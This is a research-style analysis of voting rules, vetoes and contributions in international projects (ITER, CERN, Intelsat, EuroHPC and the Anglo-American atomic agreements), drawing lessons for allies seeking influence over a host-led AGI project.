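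The assessors said ITER's leadership was weak and lacked a sense of urgency. They also criticised ITER for having no baseline schedule, an agreed timetable for measuring progress. The last official completion date, 2019, dated from 2008, and hardly anyone still believed in it. The assessors found that the central staff had not seen their own success as depending on that of the domestic agencies, and thought they should. Their 11 recommendations included stronger systems engineering, a realistic schedule and a simpler bureaucracy, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014).

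The assessors also urged the Council to start acting like a board of directors. An Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011, so the members already knew about them. They could have acted through their votes on the Council, but they had not used those votes effectively.

Governments also influenced appointments in the central organization. Each member supplied one deputy director-general, according to ITER's *Council takes important technical and managerial decisions*. Osamu Motojima, the Director-General at the time, told Physics Today that he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best-qualified person to a key post regardless of nationality. The Council's chairman, the American appointee Robert Iotti, replied that Motojima had always had that freedom but had not always been willing to resist political pressure. Both accounts imply that members were pressing for particular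 appointments. Such influence can affect a project a good deal, but it is far less than the power to direct it.

### What changed under Bigot

In March 2015 the Council appointed Bernard Bigot as Director-General and endorsed an action plan that responded to the assessment, according to the *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union* by Fusion for Energy, the EU's domestic agency. The main governance change was an Executive Project Board, which brought the heads of the seven domestic agencies together with the central organization to make decisions quickly. Agency representatives had previously held the rank of deputy director-general inside the central team, which caused confusion about who worked for whom, according to the American Security Project's *The ITER Council Convened on France in June*.

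The reform therefore gave the agencies a regular part in joint decisions but kept the system of national contributions in kind. Physics Today reported that an outside committee that later reviewed Bigot's new schedule and budget praised his leadership and found that performance had improved substantially. The committee still criticized the teamwork between the central organization and the agencies, despite his efforts.

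Better management did not prevent further delay. The first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, was originally due in 2018, but in 2016 the Council moved it to 2025. In June 2024, a new plan scheduled the first fusion operation for 2035, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks* described how, by that June, builders had found defective welds on cooling pipes and misaligned surfaces where sections of the vacuum vessel were to meet.

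Recent results look better. In November 2025 ITER reported that its schedule and cost indices had stayed above 1.0 for two years, meaning work was ahead of plan and under budget. That plan dates from 2024 and had already allowed for the earlier delays.

The Council's basic structure has lasted. All seven members, including Russia, met in June 2026 under a Japanese chairman, according to ITER (2026). The Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, was previously acting director of the European domestic agency, so he knew the system from the agencies' side.

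### Whether delay can buy a say

Most of ITER's delays came from difficult engineering, disputes over who would pay for changes, and seven separate procurement systems. They do not look like deliberate attempts to win concessions. The clearest cases of a member holding back on purpose come from the US Congress.

In December 2007 Congress withheld the money for ITER for the 2008 fiscal year. The administration requested $214.5 million for the whole of the next fiscal year, and Congress released about $20.5 million for the first five months, according to AIP's *NRC Committee Reviews DOE Fusion Plan* (2008). A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, warned that the decision to withhold the money put the United States at risk of losing its place in the project and the benefits that went with it. There is no sign that ITER changed course in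 response.

The events of 2014 are stronger evidence of influence. In April Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the subcommittee that funds the Department of Energy, threatened to delete the $150 million requested for ITER. The Department told her that it had bluntly demanded a response to every recommendation in the Madia assessment. According to Physics Today, ITER's leaders pursued the reforms in response to both the assessment and pressure from Congress.

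This still does not show that the United States changed something the host wanted. The Council, including the EU, had unanimously approved the reforms in February, two months before the hearing, and nothing suggests that the EU had to be forced. American pressure probably sped up reforms that most members had come to accept. The Senate's threat concerned money, so a member paying entirely in cash could have made the same threat.

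Two of the treaty's provisions are meant to limit threats of this kind. Members other than the host could not withdraw during the first ten years, and a member that withdraws still owes its share of the construction cost. But disputes go to consultation and mediation, and to any further procedure only if the parties agree, so the other members could not take Congress to a tribunal without American consent.

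Delay was also expensive for members who had not caused it. The lower of two official estimates of the American contribution was $3.9 billion, including $1 billion to allow for an expected delay of three to four years. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Department of Energy could not set a firm baseline for its costs, partly because the international schedule was unreliable. The United States could slow the project by withholding its components, but it had no comparable way to make the other members deliver on time.

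Members also lose control of their hardware once they deliver it. Under the draft financial rules, ownership of a component normally passed to the central organization when it accepted the component. Japan still decides which uses of its Space Station laboratory count as peaceful, but a member that builds an ITER magnet keeps no such right over it. Members can still withhold money. In 2023 ITER received €541 million in cash contributions and recorded €82 million of contributions in kind.

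Japan won the largest concessions from the host, and won them before the treaty existed. By December 2003 the negotiators were deadlocked between a European site and a Japanese one. Japan accepted the European site in 2005, and in return the EU agreed to support a Japanese nominee as Director-General, to transfer work equal to about 10% of construction costs to Japanese suppliers, and to accept more Japanese staff than Japan's share would justify. The EU also promised €339 million for joint fusion work in Japan, a sum Japan would match.

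Japan won this package because it had a credible site of its own and could hold up an agreement that everyone wanted. The size of its contribution does not explain the package, since South Korea bears the same 9.09% of construction and received nothing similar. Japan gained contracts and posts but no extra votes during construction. The treaty also forbids the Director-General to take instructions from any government.

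An ally supplying part of an AGI project might have less power to delay it than ITER's members have to delay ITER. A reactor cannot run with a gap in its vacuum vessel, but a data centre missing 10% of its chips can run on the other 90%. Even an ally that supplied something indispensable could delay a dangerous training run only by delaying the project's other work too.

### CERN and the American contribution

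At CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, each member state has one vote in the Council, regardless of how much it pays. Under rules that CERN (2023) adopted, any five members can also call an extraordinary session to put a matter before the others.

The United States has never been a member of CERN, although it helped build CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider. In 1997 it agreed to contribute $531 million, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The Department of Energy provided $200 million of this in equipment and materials for the collider. Another $250 million from the Department and $81 million from the National Science Foundation went to ATLAS and CMS, two detectors that record the collisions.

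In return the United States became an "observer with special rights". Observers can attend CERN Council meetings but cannot vote. American physicists nevertheless work on both detectors, and American national laboratories coordinated the US contribution to building them. The arrangement evidently suited the US government, which signed a further agreement with CERN in 2015 that renews automatically every five years. The American Academy puts the cost of upgrading the collider and the two detectors at about $550 million.

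The United States received a vote in ITER, and a veto on the largest questions, for contributing 9% of construction, but it received neither at CERN for contributing $531 million, much of it also in hardware. The difference came from the membership rules in the two founding treaties, so an ally that wants a vote has to secure it in the treaty and cannot count on getting one later by contributing hardware.

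The United States could accept using CERN without a vote in its decisions partly because the laboratory publishes its results. ITER's members also share the project's knowledge on equal terms, regardless of what they paid. The host of an AGI project might share far less, which would make use without a vote worth less to an ally.

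## What happens when votes are tied to investment or use?

A council member has voting power only if its vote can change the result, so its share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. The Banzhaf index, published by the American lawyer John Banzhaf in 1965, measures a member's power by how often its vote would change the result. The calculation covers every possible combination of the other members voting yes, from none of them to all of them. A combination is a "swing" if a proposal would fail without the member's vote and pass with it. The index is the number of swings divided by the number of combinations.

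Suppose a host has 52 votes and three allies have 16 each. For any one member, the other three can combine in eight ways. The result depends heavily on how large a majority the rules require:

| Majority required | Who must agree | Host's swings | Each ally's swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | The host | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Two thirds | The host and any one ally | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| 80% | The host and any two allies | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
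| 85% | All four members | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Under simple majority, the three allies have no power, because the host holds 52% of the votes and they hold 48%. An ally that paid more and raised its votes from 16 to 20 would gain nothing as long as the host kept more than half. If a decision needs two thirds of the votes, an ally's vote matters only when the host votes yes and both the other allies vote no. If it needs 85%, every ally has a veto, because the host and two allies together have only 84 votes. Under ITER's draft voting rules, the EU's vote decides the outcome in 41 of the 64 ways the other members can vote, and every other member's vote does so in 11.

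The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but some governments regularly vote together. If two of the three allies always voted with the host, the third would never affect a result under a two-thirds threshold. The index also leaves out the power to write proposals.

High thresholds do not always protect smaller members. The International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial difficulty, requires 85% of the votes for some of its most important decisions, such as changing members' quotas, the subscriptions that largely determine their votes. The United States, with about 16.5% of the votes, is the only one of roughly 190 members that can block such a decision alone. Japan, China and Germany could block one together. In 2010 the members agreed on reforms that would shift some votes to emerging economies, but these took effect only in 2016, after the US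 Congress approved them.

In the four-member example, the 85% threshold protects the allies because each has more than 15% of the votes, enough to block a decision alone. Under the same rule, an ally with 10% would need a partner to block anything. A host with 52% could block any decision by itself.

### How Intelsat set its members' votes

Intelsat was the international organisation that owned and ran the first global communications satellite system. The United States had the technology and money to build such a system alone. Forethought describes how COMSAT, a private company established under a 1962 US law, raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before there was any international agreement. The US government still wanted partners. It hoped for a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and a system that would reach developing countries, and it needed other countries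 to build or permit ground stations.

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc instead. The United States insisted on bringing Canada, Australia and Japan into the talks as a counterweight.

The result was two interim agreements in August 1964, which the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces. They gave each member a quota, a percentage that set its share of the cost, its share of ownership and its number of votes on the governing committee. The negotiators estimated the cost at $200 million, so the United States, with a quota of 61%, would pay $122 million and have 61 votes, while Japan would pay $4 million and have two.

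Britain had 8.4 votes, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and the other European states 9.9 between them. Canada had 3.75 and Australia 2.75. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but the treaty's annex lists 61.0%. A seat on the committee required a quota of at least 1.5%. Nine of the 19 founding members met this on their own, and the others could combine their quotas to share a seat.

The negotiators set the quotas by expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure by including calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

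Investment, expected use and votes therefore matched at first, but actual use could diverge from the quotas. Members asked for the capacity they wanted, and the committee had to meet those requests as far as it could, giving "due consideration" to quotas. Users paid for what they received, and the part of the charge that covered the cost of capital went to the owners in proportion to their quotas.

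Suppose Japan owned 2% of Intelsat's system but accounted for 4% of its use, and users paid $10 million towards capital costs that year. Japan would pay $400,000 and get $200,000 back as an owner. Members that used more than their ownership share thus compensated members that had paid for capacity they didn't need. Intelsat's prices corrected such mismatches automatically, whereas Space Station partners barter to correct them.

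Heavier use did not bring Japan more votes under these agreements, but a member could lose votes by investing less. If the project needed more than the original $200 million, a member could decline to pay its share of the increase, and its quota would fall if others paid that share instead.

### What the allies could block

The committee had to try for unanimity. If it failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough, and the United States had that majority on its own. A higher threshold applied to fourteen matters, including the type of satellite system, the budget, charges to users, large contracts, launches and COMSAT's fee. These needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, or 73.5 votes at the start. The United States could block any of them, because the other members together had only 39 votes.

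The size of the margin mattered because Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes between them. Even with their support, the United States was four votes short of the 12.5 it needed from other members, so it had to win votes from Europe. The European states had 30.5 votes and could block a proposal if they voted together. But the United States and the three non-European allies could pass it if Britain, France or West Germany joined them.

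On some matters the margin fell to 8.5 votes after 60 days without a decision. Canada, Australia and Japan together could then supply all the extra votes, so Europe could delay the decision but not prevent it. Britain's 8.4 votes alone would not have been enough. The lower margin applied to the choice of the basic global system, and to particular budget items, contracts and launches for that system and the first satellites. Later improvements to the system still needed a margin of 12.5 votes.

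If the European states voted as a bloc, there were five voters, and the Banzhaf counts at the start were:

| Voter | Votes | Swings with a margin of 12.5 | Swings with a margin of 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61 | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| European bloc | 30.5 | 8 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Canada | 3.75 | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Australia | 2.75 | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Japan | 2 | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

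With the higher margin, Europe had as much voting power as the United States, though it had paid half as much, and the three smaller allies had paid for votes that could not affect the outcome. With the lower margin, those three each gained the same small amount of power, even though Canada had contributed nearly twice as much as Japan.

Many decisions were not on the list of 14, including how much satellite capacity to allot for each ground station. If an ally had asked for more capacity than was available, the American majority could have decided how much it received. The ally would have joined to obtain that capacity, but its vote could not have changed the decision.

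The agreements also provided for new members. The original members' quotas would shrink proportionally to make room, but the newcomers' initial quotas could not total more than 17%. The American quota could therefore fall from 61% to about 50.6% at the lowest (Forethought puts the minimum at 50.5%), so the United States would keep its majority on ordinary business after admitting them.

New members also threatened Europe's veto, because the required margin stayed at 12.5 votes while Europe's quotas shrank. Once newcomers had about 4.4% of the votes, they could join the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan to pass a decision that every European state opposed. At 17%, they could supply the whole margin themselves. The newcomers might not all have voted with Washington, but an ally that negotiates a veto in an AGI project should check whether it would still hold after new members join.

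COMSAT gave the United States further influence because it managed the system for all the members as well as casting the American votes. As manager, it prepared the budgets, recommended the type of satellite and chose contractors, although the committee had to approve any contract over $500,000. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, COMSAT had a good deal of real authority even on the 14 matters where the allies had formal authority.

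The most important early choice was which kind of satellite to use. *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes the main options. A satellite about 22,300 miles up stays above the same point on Earth, and three of them can cover nearly everything except the polar regions. Satellites in lower orbits move across the sky, so a global system needs many more of them.

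The US government preferred the high orbit because it would make ground stations cheaper and serve developing countries better. Intelsat adopted that orbit, launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969. Forethought reports that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. COMSAT may have adjusted its proposals to win European support before a vote, but there is no clear case of the allies stopping something the United States wanted.

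### Why the United States gave up its majority

The 1964 agreements were temporary. The committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference to consider them. Any arrangements the members adopted had to let all of them contribute to general policy.

Negotiations began in February 1969 and produced an agreed text in May 1971. The new agreement came into force after two thirds of the states in the interim agreement had accepted it. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) records the date as 12 February 1973.

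According to Forethought, the new agreement capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. The United States could no longer win a simple majority by itself, though it could still block anything that needed more than 60% of the votes. The agreement also ended COMSAT's management, with a transition lasting until 1979, and gave members a procedure for setting up separate regional systems.

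The allies' contributions do not explain this change well. A cap on votes matters only when a member would otherwise have more, so this cap weakened the link between contribution and votes. If the members had kept the old formula and admitted more states, the United States would still have had its majority.

Europe's growing technical capacity is a better explanation, but the timing fits poorly. In 1964 all sides expected the American lead to shrink and European bargaining power to grow. Yet Europe still had no communications satellite when the conference agreed the new text. The first, built by France and Germany, was launched on an American rocket in 1974, and Europe's own launcher, Ariane, first flew in 1979. European governments therefore could not have left and built an equivalent system in 1971, although the United States may have expected that they soon could.

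The promised renegotiation probably mattered most. It gave the allies a date on which the United States had to discuss the rules again, and it established the principle that everyone should have a say. Europe had obtained that promise in return for accepting American control in the early years, and by 1969 the United States had the system it wanted. Forethought argues that the United States agreed to the exchange because the choice of satellite came early and mattered more to it than later decisions.

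The promise could not have forced the United States to accept a 40% cap. The interim agreements stayed in force until a permanent one replaced them, so a failed conference would have left the American majority intact. American officials expected the United States to lose some influence, and had proposed moving gradually to an international manager while keeping COMSAT for the time being. The 1973 terms do not fully meet the test of effective control, because the United States had planned for at least part of what it conceded.

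The allies also had bargaining power that did not depend on their investment. A satellite telephone call to another country needed a ground station there, and the satellites needed radio frequencies, which an international body allocated with one vote per country. A host building AGI may need much less from its allies once the facility is running, because it can use a model at home without anyone else's cooperation.

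Japan and Australia had started with fewer than five votes between them, but they offered a compromise in the final negotiations, when the conference had several competing proposals. A working group drafted the new agreement from that compromise. The United States had originally brought both countries into the talks to balance Europe.

An ally could ask for a similar promise of renegotiation in an AGI project, but the promise's value would depend on what the host expected to happen in the meantime. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence if it expects its lead to grow. An ally would do better with interim terms that expired on a fixed date, because the host would then lose something if the talks failed.

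### How EuroHPC divides computing time and votes

EuroHPC is the joint body through which the European Union and a group of European states buy and run supercomputers. In nearly the reverse of Intelsat's arrangements, it allocates computing time strictly according to contributions but ties votes to them for only a few decisions.

Under the European Union's 2021 regulation, the Union's share of a machine's time equals its share of the cost, up to 50% for the largest machines and 35% for mid-range ones. The host state gets the rest. If several states host the machine together, they agree on how to divide it.

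Suppose the Union pays 35% of the cost of a mid-range machine. It gets 350 of every 1,000 hours of machine time. Users from any EU member state can apply for those hours, even if their government paid nothing towards the machine. If an upgrade later increases the machine's capacity, the Union also gets extra time in proportion to its contribution. A clause like this would protect an ally if the host improved the original AGI facility, but not if the host built a better one elsewhere.

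The Union always has half the votes on EuroHPC's governing board and must cast them together. The rules for the states' half vary with the decision:

| Decision | How the states' half of the votes works | Majority required |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules for the Union's time, commercial fees, new members | Equal votes for all participating states | The Union and at least half of the states' votes |
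| Purchasing plans and choice of host | Only EU member states vote | The Union and 55% of member states, with 65% of their population |
| Tenders for a machine, and its later transfer or sale | In proportion to each state's contribution to that machine | 75% of all votes |

Contributions in kind count towards a state's votes on tenders and disposal, but only if an independent expert or auditor has certified them beforehand.

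Even where votes follow contributions, a large contributor may have no power. In the mid-range example, suppose the host state pays 45% of the cost and a partner state pays the remaining 20%. The two states could agree to give the partner a 20% share of the time. On the choice of supplier, the Union would have 50 votes, the host state 34.6 and the partner 15.4. The Union and the host state could reach the required 75 votes without the partner, but neither could reach 75 with only the partner's support.

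The partner's vote would therefore never change the result, although the partner would still receive 200 of every 1,000 hours. Each euro it pays gives it more use, but its vote could make a difference only if it paid at least as much as the host state.

According to the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 20 January 2026 extends the system to "AI gigafactories". These are facilities big enough to develop very large AI models and run them for many users. A consortium, which may include private companies, sets up and operates each gigafactory.

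The European Union's amendment allows the Union to pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure. The participating states must at least match this, and the consortium covers the rest and all the running costs. The Union and the states receive computing time in proportion to their capital contributions. If the Union and one state each paid 17% of a €4 billion facility, each would invest €680 million and get 170 of every 1,000 hours.

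The Union can also commit in advance to buying computing time of the same value instead of contributing capital. If it contributes capital, EuroHPC owns the corresponding part of the equipment for at least five years. If the consortium takes over that part afterwards, the Union receives the part's remaining value as additional computing time.

### Who decides on security and outsiders

EuroHPC's participating states vote equally on the most sensitive questions about its supercomputers, regardless of what they contributed. The governing board may give computing time to users from any country in the world if it finds good reason, and a government that paid for most of a machine has no more say in that decision than one that paid nothing.

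The Union decides alone on security. When it considers a case essential for its security and defence, it can ask EuroHPC's executive director for direct access to the supercomputers, and the director must grant it. The board sets the conditions for such access in advance but does not vote on each request. The 2021 regulation said that use of the supercomputers should focus on civilian applications, but the 2026 version omits those words.

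For gigafactories, the board makes the rules for using the Union's time on security projects or on projects it considers strategic. The rules need approval from the Union and from 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the member states' total population. A state's financial contribution again doesn't affect its vote.

States that help to fund a particular gigafactory get an additional right. They sit with the Commission on a public governance body, whose approval the consortium needs for three kinds of decision:

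- access agreements with organisations from outside the EU that might raise concerns about its security or strategic interests
- major changes to the facility's ownership, finances or control, including moving critical assets out of the EU
- a significant change in the facility's strategic purpose

The governing board also makes some decisions about this body. The states' votes on those decisions are weighted by their contributions to the gigafactory, and each decision needs 75% of all votes.

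In the €4 billion example, the Union and the state provide 34% of the capital, and the consortium cannot make these decisions without the body's approval. Minority funders can therefore hold a veto over selected decisions if the founding rules provide for one. The regulation leaves the body's working arrangements to a separate agreement for each gigafactory. A second state that paid only 5% would have to use that agreement to negotiate the right to block a decision by itself.

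The three reserved decisions concern deployment and strategy more than safety. The consortium does not need the body's approval to begin an ordinary training run. If a model behaved dangerously in a test, the consortium would decide whether to continue training it, unless the agreement for that gigafactory or another law provided otherwise.

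## Has an ally ever held a veto over a strategic weapons project led by the United States?

From August 1943 to January 1948, Britain had a written right to veto American use of an atomic bomb against any other country. Britain never exercised the veto and gave it up, along with part of its uranium, in a bargain with the United States. Allies later gained other kinds of influence over American nuclear weapons in Europe, such as a launch key or a seat on a planning committee. Unlike ITER and Intelsat, these arrangements had no formula for converting contributions into votes, so each ally's influence depended on bargaining, geography and American law.

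### What Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec

Britain was at first ahead of the United States in research on the atomic bomb. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. Britain started the first research project to design such a weapon in 1941, and its findings helped persuade American officials to take the idea seriously. Roosevelt proposed a joint effort that autumn, but British officials responded slowly because they thought they had less to gain.

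Within a year the Americans had overtaken them. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, warned Churchill that its early work was a "dwindling asset" and that Britain should trade it for a merger while it still could. Early in 1943 the Americans stopped sharing much of what they knew. Churchill appealed to Roosevelt directly, and the two leaders signed a secret agreement in Quebec on 19 August. Roosevelt and Churchill's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which refers to the bomb project by its British code name, "Tube Alloys", has five clauses:

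- Neither country would use the weapon against the other.
- Neither would use it against a third party without the other's consent.
- Neither would give third parties any information about it except by mutual consent.
- The American president would set the terms on which Britain shared any industrial or commercial advantages after the war.
- A Combined Policy Committee in Washington would agree the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and plant, and settle questions about what the agreement meant.

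The clauses on use and disclosure gave each country a veto over the other. Churchill gave up any claim to industrial benefits beyond what the president considered "fair and just", giving as the reason that the United States carried the heavy burden of production. Britain therefore had an equal say over the use of the bomb but no fixed share of the project's peacetime benefits. An ally that owns 10% of a computer's hours and has no vote would be in roughly the opposite position.

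Britain received some, but not all, of the information. Scientists in the two countries who worked on the same part of the project could exchange information fully. For large plants, which were the expensive part and the hardest to copy, the Committee had to approve separate arrangements for each kind of work.

The Committee had three American members, two British and one Canadian. The agreement set no voting rule for the Committee and left it under the governments' control, so the American members could not outvote Britain on the use of the bomb. Canada supplied uranium, hosted a joint laboratory in Montreal and had a seat on the Committee, but it was not a party to the agreement and so had no right to withhold consent.

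Britain's contribution explains only part of its veto. Roosevelt's relationship with Churchill and the wider wartime alliance probably account for much of what Britain obtained at Quebec. The agreement's preamble gives speed as the reason for pooling "brains and resources", and roughly twenty British scientists went on to work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. But by 1943 the United States was paying most of the cost and could have finished without them, though perhaps later. Britain had much more to trade in 1941, before it handed over its early findings, yet it asked for less.

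The veto over disclosure also restricted Britain. In late 1944 American officials objected strongly when Hans von Halban, a physicist who had worked on the British side of the project, discussed it with a French colleague in Paris. The agreement made it harder for Britain to honour its obligations to the French scientists who had joined it in 1940.

### How Britain consented to the bombing of Japan

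On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, a British member of the Committee, told London that the Americans would soon need to know Britain's views on using the bomb. Churchill and Anderson discussed what form Britain's consent should take, and Churchill initialled the text on 1 July.

Wilson delivered Britain's consent at the Pentagon three days later, twelve days before the first test of a bomb. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records that the British government "concurred in the use of the T. A. weapon against Japan". The Committee took note that the two governments had agreed. Britain set no conditions about targets, warnings or the number of bombs.

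The United States took the agreement seriously enough to ask for Britain's consent. At the same meeting, Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, explained what he had advised President Truman to tell Stalin about the bomb, another matter on which the two countries had promised to act together. Britain also accepted its part in the bombing, sending a scientist and a military officer to the Pacific island from which the bombers took off. The two men flew in the observation plane behind the aircraft that bombed Nagasaki.

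Historians disagree about whether Britain could have refused. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) describes two established interpretations and rejects parts of both. John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, who wrote official British histories, thought British officials knew their opinion would hardly matter and left the question to the Americans. They also noted that Britain hoped to win American cooperation after the war by causing no difficulty. Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein instead stressed Churchill's own aims. In their account, he wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and supported its use partly to keep Britain in the project.

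Hymans objects that both accounts treat Britain as having a single view. In March 1944 Anderson told Churchill that the alternatives were international control of atomic energy or an arms race with the Soviet Union. Anderson asked to brief the War Cabinet and the military chiefs, but Churchill refused. He wrote "What can they do about it?" on one of Anderson's requests to inform more people.

Anderson and his colleagues then helped the Danish physicist Niels Bohr put the case for international control to Churchill and Roosevelt. Churchill scolded Bohr in May 1944, and that September the two leaders rejected the idea at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. They also recorded there for the first time that they would consider using the bomb against Japan. Anderson's group had hoped that talks on international control would come before the bomb was first used, and such talks might have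 restricted how the Allies used it.

Two other members of Churchill's small atomic circle also had doubts. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, went to Stimson on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, worried about an arms race but wrote in March 1945 that he did not believe Britain could intervene in the American debate at that stage. Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill as prime minister days before Hiroshima, later said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

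This evidence shows that Britain had more room to argue than Ehrman and Gowing allowed, particularly in the spring and summer of 1944, when American policy was less settled. It does not show that anyone in London proposed to withhold consent. A flat refusal in July 1945 could have worked only by persuading the United States, which held the bombs, the aircraft and the island. It would also have risked the post-war cooperation that Britain wanted. A request for a warning, or for talks with the Soviet Union first, seems more realistic, but Britain never made either a condition of its consent.

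The Quebec veto therefore fails the test of effective control. The United States wanted to use the bomb, Britain agreed, and there is no sign that American planners dropped an option because they expected Britain to object. Secrecy weakened the veto further, because only a few people in Britain knew enough to advise on it and Churchill kept the decision to himself.

### How Britain lost its veto

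At Hyde Park, Roosevelt had also promised Churchill that atomic cooperation would continue after the war. Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, repeated the promise in November 1945 in a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation", according to a summary in the U.S. Department of State files. At about the same time, Anderson and General Leslie Groves, the American head of the bomb project, drafted terms to replace the Quebec Agreement. Their draft would have required only "prior consultation" before use, not consent, so British negotiators were willing to weaken the veto within months of Hiroshima. According to the State Department's record of a meeting, Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor, pointed out that the draft would also have ended the president's say over Britain's commercial use of atomic energy.

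The Committee never turned the draft into an agreement. Britain wanted either atomic weapons or the data it needed to make its own, according to Truman's account in Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*. The talks deadlocked on 15 April 1946. Attlee argued that full cooperation must include a full exchange of information and urged King to support that reading. King declined, according to a memorandum in the U.S. Department of State files.

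In the summer of 1946, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it. The Act prohibited the government from sharing restricted atomic information with any foreign country, including Britain, and so ended an exchange promised in the Quebec Agreement. Roosevelt had never submitted that agreement to the Senate, and Congress did not learn of it until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). The Act left Britain's consent right in place, at least on paper.

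Senior senators wanted that right removed when they learned of it. Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a meeting at which Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper discussed the Quebec Agreement in connection with long-term aid to Europe under the Marshall Plan. The aid needed the support of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which Vandenberg chaired, and Britain would be one of the main recipients. The U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) records that Robert Lovett, the department's second-ranking official, told the British and Canadians that Washington had held the talks earlier than planned to keep the subject out of the congressional debate on aid.

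Britain, however, had stockpiled about 3,200 tons of uranium, which the Americans needed because the US Atomic Energy Commission was so short of ore that it feared it would have to close some operations. British negotiators arrived with orders not to ship any of it, according to *Statement by the Under Secretary of State* (Lovett, 1948). The Americans replied that nobody in the Western world would be secure if American bomb production suffered. The British team went home halfway through the talks and returned ready to make a deal.

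The three governments recorded the result in the Committee's minutes on 7 January 1948 as a *modus vivendi*, an informal working arrangement that did not need Senate approval. The text appears with Gullion's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1948). It cancelled all their earlier atomic agreements, apart from a few on matters such as patents and buying ore:

| Matter | Britain's position before | Britain's position after |
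|---|---|---|
| American use of the bomb | Could refuse consent | No right |
| Disclosure of secrets to other countries | Could refuse consent | Due prior consultation |
| Ore from the Belgian Congo | About half | None in 1948 or 1949 |
| Uranium already in Britain | About 3,200 tons | About 2,030 tons for its own programme, with the rest available to meet American shortages |
| American technical information | Barred by the McMahon Act | Exchange in agreed areas, as far as national laws allowed |
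| Peacetime industry | On terms set by the president | Restriction ended |

The 2,030 tons consisted of 600 for two reactors, 770 in processing and 660 in reserve. By these figures the United States could draw on about 1,170 tons of the British stock, a little under half of what it expected to need in one year.

Britain gave up its veto and part of its share in the same negotiation and received little in return. It gained information on subjects such as radiation safety and the chemical extraction of uranium. Lovett told Congress, "We stand to learn more than we give." Britain also regained its freedom in industry, although the president's terms had probably become less important as Britain built its own atomic programme. Canada was on the British side in the talks, but Lovett reported that it had supported the American position in London.

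Uranium gave Britain more bargaining power than its scientists' wartime work did, because the Americans already had that work but still needed ore. Britain still lost the veto. It depended on American money for its recovery and on the American bomb for its defence, so it had reasons to keep American bomb production going. The senators clearly thought the veto was worth removing, which suggests it might have constrained a later president more than it constrained Truman in 1945.

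### From consent to being kept informed

During the Korean War, Attlee tried to regain some of Britain's say over the use of the bomb. In November 1950 Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he was considering using it, and Attlee flew to Washington. Truman's advisers had a paper recommending that he make no commitment restricting American action.

According to Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record* (1950), Truman told Attlee on 7 December 1950 that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, and Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not make it any better.

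The promise lasted a day. Truman's advisers drafted a public statement for 8 December that expressed only the president's desire to keep the prime minister informed of developments that might lead to the bomb's use, and Attlee accepted it. American officials then asked their British counterparts to delete the original promise from their minutes. The British deleted it from the copy they exchanged with Washington but kept it in their own files.

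Britain regained much of its access to American weapons information in a 1958 treaty, after it had built and tested its own atomic and hydrogen bombs. The launch of the first Soviet satellite in 1957 had also made the United States more willing to cooperate. The treaty did not restore Britain's right to veto American use of the bomb, but by then Britain could decide when to use its own.

### The two keys to the Thor missiles

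Britain did acquire a more limited veto, over American weapons launched from its territory. The United States began stationing nuclear-capable bombers there in the late 1940s. In January 1952 Truman and Churchill announced that any use of the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision". But Britain had no physical means of stopping an armed American bomber from taking off.

Britain held a veto over the launch of its Thor missiles. The United States supplied 60 of them under an agreement of February 1958, and they could reach Moscow from sites in eastern England. The Royal Air Force operated the missiles from 1959 to 1963, while the warheads remained American property in American custody, as US law required. A launch required a British officer's key to start the launch sequence and an American officer's separate key to arm the warhead.

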